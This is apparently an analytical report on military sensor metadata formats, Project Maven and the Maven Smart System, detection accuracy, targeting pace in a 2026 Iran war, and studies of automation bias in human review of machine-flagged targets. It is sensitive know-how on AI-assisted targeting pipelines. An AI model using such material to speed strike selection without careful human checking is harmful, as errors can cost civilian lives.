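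STANAG 4676 covers tracks. According to NATO (2022), it is meant first to support situational awareness, with support for other missions to be added in phases. The contents list of an earlier edition, NATO (2014), includes a "lineage class", which presumably records where a track came from.

| Format | Main content |
|---|---|
| MISB ST 0903 | Detections and tracks from video |
| MISB ST 0601 | Position and state of the aircraft and camera |
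| STANAG 4609 | Video together with the data above |
| STANAG 4607 | Radar detections |
| STANAG 4676 | Tracks |
| Cursor on Target | Type, place and time of one object or event |

### Inside an ST 0903 record

ImpleoTV's *Getting started with MISB 0903* includes a sample record for programmers. These are its main fields.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 28 | Detections in this frame |
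| Targets reported | 1 | Detections included in the record |
| Frame number | 78,000 | The video frame they came from |
| Frame width and height | 1,920 and 1,080 | Size of the frame in pixels |
| Target centre | 409,600 | Pixel at the middle of the target |
| Box corners | 409,600 and 409,600 | Top-left and bottom-right pixels |
| Priority | 2 | The target's rank |
| Confidence | 50 | The detection's score, in percent |

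The format counts pixels from the top-left corner, row by row:

pixel number = column + (row − 1) × frame width

Pixel 409,600 is therefore in column 640 of row 214, because 640 + 213 × 1,920 = 409,600. The centre and both corners of the box are the same pixel, so the box is one pixel wide. These are obviously placeholder values, but the record would pass the checks on counts and frame size in ImpleoTV's own software, because a receiver can only check whether a record is consistent and can't confirm that there was a truck.

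The priority number lets later programs handle the most important targets first. No field records the reasons for the ranking, and the same words can mean something different in the next system. In Palantir's *Target Priority*, part of the company's defence software, the number is the priority "with which to engage" a type of target. If a translator between the systems copied one field directly into the other, a suggestion about where to look would become a ranking of what to attack.

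ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* lists separate confidence fields for the detection, the track and the object's class. The software might report 95 percent confidence that something is there, 60 percent that it is the same vehicle as a minute ago, and 40 percent that it is a truck. A display with room for only one of these numbers has to leave out the other two.

The record can also list the algorithms that produced its contents, and each track can refer to the one that produced it. An object's class comes with a reference to an *ontology*, the vocabulary that defines the class. The reference matters because "truck" may include pickups in one vocabulary but not in another. The record can also hold an image chip or a link to one. According to ImpleoTV, one purpose of the standard is to convey the "evidential support" for tracks.

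### What a receiver learns about dropped detections

The sample record has two counts because the software may cull detections before sending them. ImpleoTV's *VMTI_Packet Class Reference* defines the first as the number of targets detected in the frame and the second as the number reported after culling. If the software detects 400 vehicles in one frame but the radio can send details of only 50, the record contains the counts 400 and 50, followed by the details of those 50 vehicles.

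400 − 50 = 350 dropped, or 87.5 percent

The receiver can check that the second count matches the number of targets in the record and does not exceed the first, as the rules in ImpleoTV's *VMTI Field Dependencies* require. But it gets no position, class or score for the other 350, and the record has no field for the rule that excluded them. If the lowest confidence among the 50 is 71, an analyst would be right to assume that the rest scored lower if the software ranked detections by confidence. But if it ranked them by location, the 350 could include a truck with a score of 95 on a road nobody had marked as important.

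The next record might also show 402 detections and 50 sent, but the receiver could not tell whether the software had dropped the same vehicles. A car that ranks about fiftieth may be included in one frame and left out of the next. A tracker on the ground would treat each absence as a missed detection, and could break the car's track or attach it to another vehicle. Running the tracker on the aircraft, before the software culls detections, avoids these errors.

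The 400 detections also differ from the number of moving vehicles in the scene. If the detector performed as Zhou and Maskell's did on the full Wright-Patterson mosaic, with 94 percent precision and 89 percent recall, about 376 of the detections would be real, out of about 422 moving vehicles. The detector would miss the other 46, so neither count would include them, and the 50 reported detections would represent at most 12 percent of the moving vehicles.

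Makers may also differ in what they count as detected. A commercial video toolkit from NVIDIA has a "tentative" state for objects that the software keeps tracking but does not report, because the track is unconfirmed or has low confidence. One maker could include such objects in the first count while another leaves them out.

### Fields a sender can omit

Beaufays and colleagues list class, colour and confidence among the items that are only "sometimes present" in ST 0903 data. Checking software applies its strictest rules to the fields needed to read a record. ImpleoTV's *VMTI Revision Detect* fails a record without a version number, because a receiver uses that number to determine which edition's rules to apply. Other ImpleoTV checks require the frame's width and height whenever a position is given in pixels.

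The standard seems to let a sender leave out the count of all detected targets, the priority and the list of algorithms. RidgeRun's *LibMISB*, a software library for creating and reading these records, supports the version number, the frame size and the reported count, but does not list those three fields. This does not prove that they are optional, and RidgeRun offers to add fields on request.

If a pod used such a library, the patrol's headquarters would receive 50 targets with no indication that there had been 400. Headquarters could not tell from the record whether the road was quiet or the software had culled most of the detections. A buyer who wants to know about culling should ask for the detected count by name in the contract, because compliance with ST 0903 may not guarantee that it is included.

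### Why confidence scores are not comparable

A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 80 percent of the detections with a score of 80 are correct. The format does not require manufacturers to calibrate their scores, and neural networks often produce scores that are too high. Suppose two pods each send 100 reports to a ground station that can display 100 in total.

| | Score on each report | Correct reports out of 100 |
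|---|---|---|
| Pod A | 90 | 60 |
| Pod B | 70 | 95 |

Sorting by score fills the screen with pod A's reports, 40 of which are wrong. Pod B's would have included only five errors.

Even a calibrated score can become misleading in a new place. Imagine an algorithm calibrated on footage in which half of the candidate objects were vehicles. A score of 80 there meant odds of 4 to 1 that the candidate was a vehicle. In a new area with more clutter, only one candidate in ten is a vehicle, so the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. If everything else stays the same, then

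new odds = 4 × 1/9 = 4 to 9

The chance that the candidate is a vehicle is now 4 ÷ 13, or 31 percent, but the screen still shows 80.

A single number also hides the difference between conflicting evidence and no evidence. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that automated identification must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the people who use it. The model in the title is a mathematical method that divides a total belief of 1 among sets of possibilities. If half of the evidence points to a truck and half to a bus, each gets 0.5. If there is no evidence, the whole 1 goes to the set "truck or bus". To get ordinary probabilities, the method splits each set's belief equally among its members:

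conflicting evidence: P(truck) = 0.5

no evidence: P(truck) = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

An ST 0903 record could list truck and bus at 50 percent each because the image is not sharp enough to tell them apart, in which case the analyst might want a sharper one. The record could also show these scores because the software has not learned anything about the vehicle, and the analyst should then ignore them.

Sending the algorithm's name and version lets the receiver look up test results for that algorithm's scores. A viewer from the video equipment maker Haivision displays the name and version along with each target's label and confidence, when the source supplies them. But someone still has to test the algorithms on the same footage, preferably from the area where they will be used.

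### What a map marker leaves out

The patrol's map needs much less than the analyst's screen. The table compares the detailed record with a basic Cursor on Target message.

| Information | ST 0903 record | Basic marker |
|---|---|---|
| Position and time | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated position error | Yes, if supplied | Yes, if supplied |
| Object class | Yes, with its vocabulary | A short type code |
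| Box or outline | Yes, if supplied | No |
| Confidence scores | Up to three | No |
| Algorithm | Yes, if supplied | No |
| Image chip | Yes, if supplied | No |
| Detected and reported counts | Yes, if supplied | No |

A Cursor on Target message also has an open section for extra details, so a translator can include the scores and identify the algorithm. These details are useful only if the receiving map program displays them, and a soldier on foot may reasonably prefer an uncluttered map. A compromise is to send the simple marker with a link to the full record.

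Translation can add information too. The type code for a vehicle normally includes a letter for friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. An ordinary ST 0903 detection of a truck doesn't include this information, so the translator must add a letter, and the safe default is "unknown". If someone set the default to "hostile" for an exercise and forgot to change it back, every truck would appear on the patrol's map as an enemy.

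The marker may not show the truck's position. Haivision's *Sensor Point of Interest (SPI) Message* describes a converter that fills in the latitude and height from the centre of the camera's image, so the marker shows where the camera is pointing. If the truck is near the edge of the image, a person who assumes the marker shows the truck will look in the wrong place.

Even a format designed for detailed data can lose some of it. Beaufays and colleagues tested the conversion of ST 0903 records into OGC Moving Features, a civilian format for objects that move. They say in their summary that all the metadata can carry over one to one, but in their detailed results, one version of the format drops the heights in a target's outline, and a general-purpose reader may not be able to interpret some object classes.

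Their software also joined detections into tracks, smoothed them and filled the gaps. A smoothed track is easier to follow, but the software calculated some of its points for moments when the camera detected nothing. Someone who receives only the finished track may not be able to tell which points were calculated. Displays can cause a similar problem. Haivision's viewer keeps a target in its list for as long as the stream is connected, even after the target has left the picture.

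Losing the origin of a detection is especially risky when a commander wants a second source. Suppose two headquarters receive the same ST 0903 record, and each sends the patrol a marker with its own identifier. The patrol's map then shows two reports of a truck, though both came from one detection. If the reports were independent and each had a 30 percent chance of being false, the chance that both were false would be 9 percent. Because they came from the same detection, it is still 30 percent.

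A marker can also go back to a wide-area sensor. According to SNC's *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features*, Cursor on Target messages trigger Gorgon Stare's tip and cue. A low-confidence detection from one sensor could therefore open a live window on another without its confidence score being passed on. The analyst might use the new window to correct a mistaken detection, provided that they do not assume the first sensor was right.

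### Open architectures and replaceable parts

Message formats let finished products exchange data, while open architectures standardise the connections inside those products so that a buyer can replace one company's part with another's. OpenVPX is a standard for rugged computer boards and the chassis that hold them. SOSA, the Sensor Open Systems Architecture, narrows OpenVPX's many options and divides a sensor system into modules with defined connections. Open Mission Systems, a US Air Force standard, defines how sensors and mission software on an aircraft exchange data and commands. A smaller example is the Mod Payload standard from Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that wrote Smart Sensor's core software. It first covered electronic-warfare and signals-intelligence equipment on drones and now also covers radios and radars.

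The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017 requires major weapons programmes approved from 2019 onwards to use a "modular open system approach" as far as practicable. This is meant to let the government add, remove or replace major components throughout a system's life, and to increase competition among suppliers. The specifications for an open system may still be restricted. The US Army, for example, releases its drone interoperability profiles only to people eligible to receive export-controlled material.

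The main benefit of open interfaces for detection software is that an armed force can install a better detector without buying a new pod. Open interfaces also make the software easier to inspect. In *The standard exchange of motion indicators by image-based trackers*, Randall and Antonisse (2011) proposed dividing an image-based tracker into five stages, from preparing the image to finding networks of related tracks, with a standard interface for each. ST 0903 grew out of the interface for the second stage, motion detection. An evaluator who records the data at each interface can find the stage at which the software lost a vehicle, which is much harder in a sealed system that outputs only alerts.

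Replacing one part with a better one can make the whole system worse. Suppose an old detector finds 89 of every 100 trucks and gives 80 of them a score of at least 60, the minimum for sending a report to the ground. A new detector finds 95 but tends to give lower scores, and only 45 reach 60. The ground now receives reports of 45 trucks instead of 80, even though the new detector did better in its own test. Every record still follows the format, and no error message appears. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, testing the detector alone similarly did not predict how the tracker would behave.

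Existing conformance tests are unlikely to catch this. The NGA's programme checks compression, file containers and data formats, and its test tool examines finished video files. The test request form from JITC (2023), the US military's interoperability test command, has separate sections for motion imagery, STANAG 4607 and STANAG 4676. According to stanag4609's *Conformance matrix*, the open-source project can verify the structure of a track record, but the quality of the track's times and positions is outside its scope.

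The law's definition of a modular approach also calls for verifying the interfaces, which is a narrower test than running the whole system. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023, requires new testing when a weapon system changes after its operational test, but it probably would not apply to a pod that only reports detections.

This risk is a reason to test the whole system after each change, which open interfaces make easier. Engineers can replay the same raw recording through the old and new versions and compare the vehicles that reach the map with those people have marked by hand. In the example above, this test would reveal the loss of 35 trucks before the new detector flew. The simplest fix would be to lower the minimum score and run the replay again.

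## Project Maven and the software analysts work with

Many of the detections that US analysts see come from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to imagery. It began with ordinary drone video. Its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, now shows detections from many kinds of sensor on one map and includes tools for planning a strike.

### A project for drone video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven with a short memo dated 26 April, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to help analysts who worked with full-motion video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against Islamic State. It would supply software to detect objects, classify them and raise alerts, and would add this software to existing systems in 90-day sprints. The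 memo does not mention wide-area imagery.

Drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch, and at times as little as 4 percent of it was reviewed. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

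*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from a book based on long interviews with Cukor and others, reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI for targeting. The two accounts are compatible if a person still approves each target, but relieving overworked analysts was evidently only part of the plan.

### Object classes and labelled images

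The first algorithms were meant to recognise 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State. The Pentagon's account doesn't list them, but the first field trials covered people, cars and types of building.

To train such software, people mark each object in a set of images and assign it a class. Government analysts and engineers sorted and cleaned Maven's footage. A commercial data-labelling company provided services on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks so that government staff could label the footage. By December 2017 they had labelled 150,000 images by hand and expected to reach a million in January. The collection later grew to at least four million images of warships and other military objects.

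The list of classes limits which distinctions the software can show an analyst. If the list includes "truck" but not "ambulance", and the labellers mark every ambulance as a truck, the software will learn to do the same. No setting on the analyst's screen can then make it distinguish the two.

### Whether Maven reached wide-area imagery

Project Maven's leaders planned to use its algorithms on wide-area imagery from Gorgon Stare. In December 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, expected the algorithms to reach Predator and Reaper video by the following summer and Gorgon Stare after that, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Shanahan called the labelling and training for Gorgon Stare a "PhD-level problem".

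A car can be hundreds of pixels long in close-up footage but is about 19 pixels long in wide-area imagery at 24 centimetres per pixel, so software trained on close-ups would be of little use on wide-area imagery. Wide-area imagery also takes far more work to label. The 14-minute Wright-Patterson recording alone has 2.3 million vehicle labels.

There is little evidence of what happened next. *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (Poulson, 2021), a study of defence subcontracts, briefly describes Google's work on Maven as using AI to "triage" wide-area motion imagery. Quartz reported on internal emails in which Google managers discussed a tool for monitoring vehicles, people and crowds across an entire city. The description sounds like wide-area imagery, but it was a sales pitch. In June 2019 Arthur Holland Michel, who had just published a book on Gorgon Stare, said that the system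 was flying over Afghanistan and Syria and that wide-area systems were not yet fully automated (Carnegie Council, *Eyes in the Sky*, 2019).

Maven has since expanded mostly in other directions. It began training models on satellite photos in 2020, partly because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) builds Maven's computer-vision models, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists overhead imagery and full-motion video as the agency's lines of work. Developers probably worked on wide-area imagery from about 2018, but no public source confirms that analysts used the results in operations, and no error rate has been published. The accuracy figures below come from other kinds of imagery.

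### From Google to Palantir

Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor. After its employees found out and protested, it decided in June 2018 not to renew the contract. According to The Intercept (2018), its executives had played the work down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) notes that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its work on Maven.

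At first, analysts saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor asked several organisations, including the data-analysis company Palantir, to build a dedicated display. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System.

### What the analyst sees

In the 2017 trials, the software drew a box around each object in the video, classified it and tracked it. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then calculated each object's coordinates and plotted them on a map. Analysts had previously done all of this by hand.

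The Maven Smart System combines imagery with a map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a display that marks potential targets with yellow boxes on live drone or satellite imagery. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and places that must not be struck. Other map layers can show aircraft, ships and supplies. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

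In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user goes from a detection to a strike within the same program. The user selects an object that the software has drawn a box around. The program lists the aircraft and weapons nearby, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can also rank the options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the available sensors.

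A 2020 exercise followed a simpler version of these steps. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how software scanned satellite images at an Army base in North Carolina and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) put the count at "six, eight, ten" by September. Copying coordinates between systems is slow and can introduce mistakes, but it also gives several people a reason to look at the detection. With a single program, they have fewer occasions to do so.

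### What the user can change

Public descriptions of the Maven Smart System don't mention filtering detections by class or confidence. The system probably has such filters, because detection records in the common video format can carry both values. But a filter can't show detections that the software never reported. Suppose the software reports only trucks that score at least 60, and an analyst lowers the display's minimum from 80 to 40. The analyst will now see trucks that score between 60 and 80, but still none below 60, because the software didn't report them.

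The table lists the main settings and whether the analyst or someone upstream controls each one. The last three rows are partly inference because neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published a full list of controls.

| Setting | Who decides | Can the analyst change it on shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Map layers on display | Analyst | Yes |
| Whether to accept a label | Analyst | Yes |
| Order of proposed targets | Analyst or targeting staff | Yes |
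| Object classes and training images | Project staff and model developers | No |
| Lowest score the software reports | Probably model developers | Probably not |
| Imagery that reaches the ground | Sensor crew and onboard software | Only by request |

Analysts can slowly influence the upstream settings by correcting wrong labels, because developers use the corrections to retrain the software. In the 2017 trial, a team of 12 supporting one type of small drone updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. How long a correction takes to reach the screen today is not public.

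### How accurate the detections are

Maven's published accuracy figures are few and mostly old.

| Date | Conditions | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017, first days | Small-drone video, Middle East; people, cars and buildings | About 60% correct | Not given |
| December 2017, about a week later | The same, after updates | About 80% correct | Not given |
| Early use, from late 2017 | Drone video, Somalia | Under 50% correct | Not given |
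| Not dated | Afghanistan, dusty ground | 70% success | Not given |
| Not dated | Philippines, jungle | 30% success | Not given |
| Published early 2024 | Tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps | About 60% correct | 84% correct |

The 2017 figures come from the Pentagon, which was keen to show early progress, and the 80 percent figure came after several days of adjusting the software to one location. Shanahan said the area had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training videos, as well as animals that the videos had not shown. The less flattering figure for Somalia comes from Manson's book, as Kraus reports. Special operations troops in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it.

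Terrain appears to matter more than any other factor in the table. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, Manson's book also describes the drop from Afghanistan to the Philippines. Models that had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground did much worse when the people walked in front of thick green jungle. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Developers could not fix such problems quickly, because training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

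The drop is larger than the one Zhang and colleagues measured when they moved a vehicle detector between two sets of satellite video. The comparison is loose because nobody has published what "success" meant in the Maven figures. Thirty percent precision would mean seven in ten of the software's boxes were wrong, which analysts would soon notice. If the figure was recall, the software missed seven in ten people, and analysts might not have noticed because the screen could still look normal.

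In the 2024 comparison, people did better than the software by 24 percentage points, but the comparison didn't test the arrangement the Pentagon describes, in which a person checks the software's output. A rough calculation of what checking could achieve starts with 100 boxes, 60 of them correct, and an analyst who judges any box correctly 84 percent of the time.

correct boxes accepted = 60 × 0.84 ≈ 50

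wrong boxes accepted = 40 × 0.16 ≈ 6

About 89 percent of the accepted boxes are now correct, better than either the software or the analyst alone. But the analyst rejects ten real objects, and everything the software never boxed is still missed. The calculation assumes that the analyst judges each box afresh. If people tend to misidentify the same objects as the software, or if the analyst has come to trust the boxes, the analyst will accept more wrong ones.

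Software can also detect things that people miss. During one early US raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This is a single anecdote, but it is a good reason to use both software and human screeners.

No newer accuracy figures appear to be public. CSIS reports that the whole system has become dramatically more efficient at handling targets since 2024, which is plausible given the progress of computer vision, but CSIS doesn't give a rate of correct detections. Current models may be far better than the table suggests, but may still do badly in places their training images don't cover.

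### The Maven Smart System in 2025 and 2026

"Maven" can mean the whole Pentagon programme, including its detection models, or only Palantir's platform, which displays the output of those models and much else. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for Palantir's licences and managed the functions that work with text. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of the platform moved to the digital office and told officials to make the platform a permanent, separately budgeted programme by the end of September.

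The geospatial agency planned for Maven to do more than draw boxes. Its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said in September 2025 that Maven would start sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. It is unclear whether that has happened.

The number of Maven users has grown very quickly. Palantir's May 2024 contract covered thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these users probably never judge a detection,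 because the system also handles planning and logistics.

NATO bought its own version of the Maven software in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. By October 2025, according to Manson, ten member states were seeking it for their own forces.

Palantir has also connected large language models to the system. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. An analyst may read a model's summary of the detections instead of looking at each box, which adds another stage at which software can omit an object. The language model was Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over permitted uses in 2026, when the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

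### The pace of targeting

Maven's first large wartime role was in Ukraine. From 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used it to find "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets, and passed their positions to Ukrainian forces. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

The numbers for the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, are much larger. Central Command reported 1,000 targets struck on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed.

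Officials have confirmed Maven's role only in general terms. Stanley said in September that it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that the command was using AI in various ways and said that people made the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In the statements CSIS relays, Palantir describes the product's features and reports that its user base doubled every six months for more than two years, but gives no count of targets in Iran. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, summarises more specific press reports that AI proposed hundreds of targets, located and ranked them, and assessed whether striking them would be legal.

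"Helped" could mean that the software found a missile launcher in a satellite image, or only that it displayed a building planners had chosen months earlier. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has said how many of the 13,000 began as computer-vision detections, or how many detections people rejected.

The best-known figures for Maven's speed describe capacity. An official at the geospatial agency told Manson that the US could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. In Iran the average was

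13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342 targets a day

The opening day reached a fifth of the claimed maximum. Aircraft, munitions and the number of worthwhile targets may have limited the campaign more than software speed did. Stanley named supply chains as a challenge in a longer war.

A faster system also leaves less time for checking, unless more people do the checking. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as one with more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With 20 people on duty at all times, a cell would have 28,800 working minutes a day.

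at 1,000 targets a day: 28,800 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 29 minutes each

at 5,000 targets a day: 28,800 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 6 minutes each

Those minutes have to cover everything the cell does for a target, including choosing a weapon and checking for civilians nearby. The number of people who checked targets in the Iran war is not public, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that commanders still make the final call but that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. One officer in Manson's book used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

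## How people work with a machine-selected picture

An officer who accepts several of an algorithm's alerts in a row may approve one that is wrong. An analyst can also miss a target because the software did not flag it. Psychologists count both errors as *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies.

Analysts can check a false alert, but nothing prompts them to look for a target the software missed. When the whole scene is on the screen, they may still notice someone digging outside the marked boxes. They can't if the aircraft sends only small windows around its detections.

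Analysts see many of the software's false alarms but few of its misses, so they get a skewed impression of how reliable it is. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) note in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* that people adjust their trust more after false alarms than after misses. Raising the detection threshold could therefore make analysts trust the software more, even though it would detect fewer people and vehicles.

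### Cues that draw attention from other targets

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), a study for the US Army, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested whether pointing out one target makes people miss another. Sixteen people, eight of them military, sat in a room and searched the hilly terrain shown on its walls for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier.

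In one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared near a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to it, but participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else. The researchers gave it more contrast than the other targets to make it easier to see.

Participants found the device 72 percent of the time when it was near a soldier, but 53 percent when it was near a tank with an arrow. They found nearly all the tanks and soldiers.

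The arrow may not explain the whole difference, since tanks and soldiers look different. Each trial also ended when the participant reported one object, so anyone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no chance to find the device. Real analysts can keep looking, although a queue of further alerts might have much the same effect as ending the trial. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis from Flinders University, gives further evidence that cues themselves cause people to miss things. People who received informative cues missed unexpected objects more often than people who received none, both in the original experiments and in virtual reality.

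Yeh and Wickens later had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and search for camouflaged targets, with cues that were either always right or right 75 percent of the time. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) reports that the less reliable cues helped less but also drew less attention away from unexpected targets. Improving a detector could therefore make analysts more likely to overlook the targets it still misses, though the total number of missed targets may fall because a better detector misses fewer.

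### How readily people follow bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines the other error, accepting wrong advice. The study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

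Respondents changed 23 percent of their answers. When the suggestion came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In five practice rounds without time pressure, respondents got an average of 2.65 right, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who had just learned that they did barely better than chance had good reason to take advice, so the curve can show who relies on AI most without showing who relies on it too much.

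Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were about the same age and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

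Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the number of easy rounds with such advice should have been about

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

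People deferred far more in a simulation of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants didn't know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

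| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot agreed with participants half the time, and when it did, they almost always kept their answers. So accuracy across all trials fell about half as much as in the table, to roughly 63 percent in the laboratory and 53 percent online.

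The participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. They also deferred to it mostly when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept them. Analysts judging a person from a few pixels may be just as unsure, and may also never learn whether they were right.

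Armed forces have both relied too heavily on automated advice and wrongly rejected it. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot air-defence system, and a practice of defaulting to its automated settings, contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

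### Rare targets and long watches

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without software. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a classic experiment in which misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Searchers become less willing to report a target, and they give up sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they also look at fewer objects in each image.

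An analyst checking alerts has the same problem. In the earlier example, nine of the 109 alerts, or about 8 percent, are real. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in 10 percent of images or fewer, untrained searchers can miss at least 40 percent of the targets. Even at a 30 percent miss rate, the analyst would dismiss about three of the nine real alerts.

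Without the software, however, the analyst would be looking for 10 targets among 10,000 people and vehicles. The software filters out most of the others, making targets about 80 times as common among the objects the analyst checks. This helps, but it also makes the remaining imagery even less rewarding to search, because only one target is left among its 9,891 objects.

Designers often set alert thresholds low because they consider misses worse than false alarms, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007). This leads to frequent false alerts, and people may then start ignoring alerts, including real ones.

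On long, quiet drone missions, people tend to pay less attention to the display over time, though their performance doesn't always drop. They may also misjudge how tiredness is affecting them. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, distinguishes fatigue's effect on performance from its effect on how people judge their own performance. A supervisor should therefore schedule breaks rather than wait for analysts to ask.

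### How much cueing helps

Good cues can make people faster and more accurate. *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013) describes an experiment in which 60 people looked for targets on several screens. With cues from both sound and touch, they searched more than 43 percent faster than without cues, missed 86 percent fewer targets and made over 77 percent fewer false reports.

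Warden and colleagues give a simple formula for how long an unaided search takes when the target looks much like everything around it:

search time = a + nT ÷ 2

Here, n is the number of other objects, T is the time to reject each one, and a is the time to confirm and report the target. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, halfway through. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a was about 4.6 seconds and T about 0.29 seconds. A perfect cue cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5.

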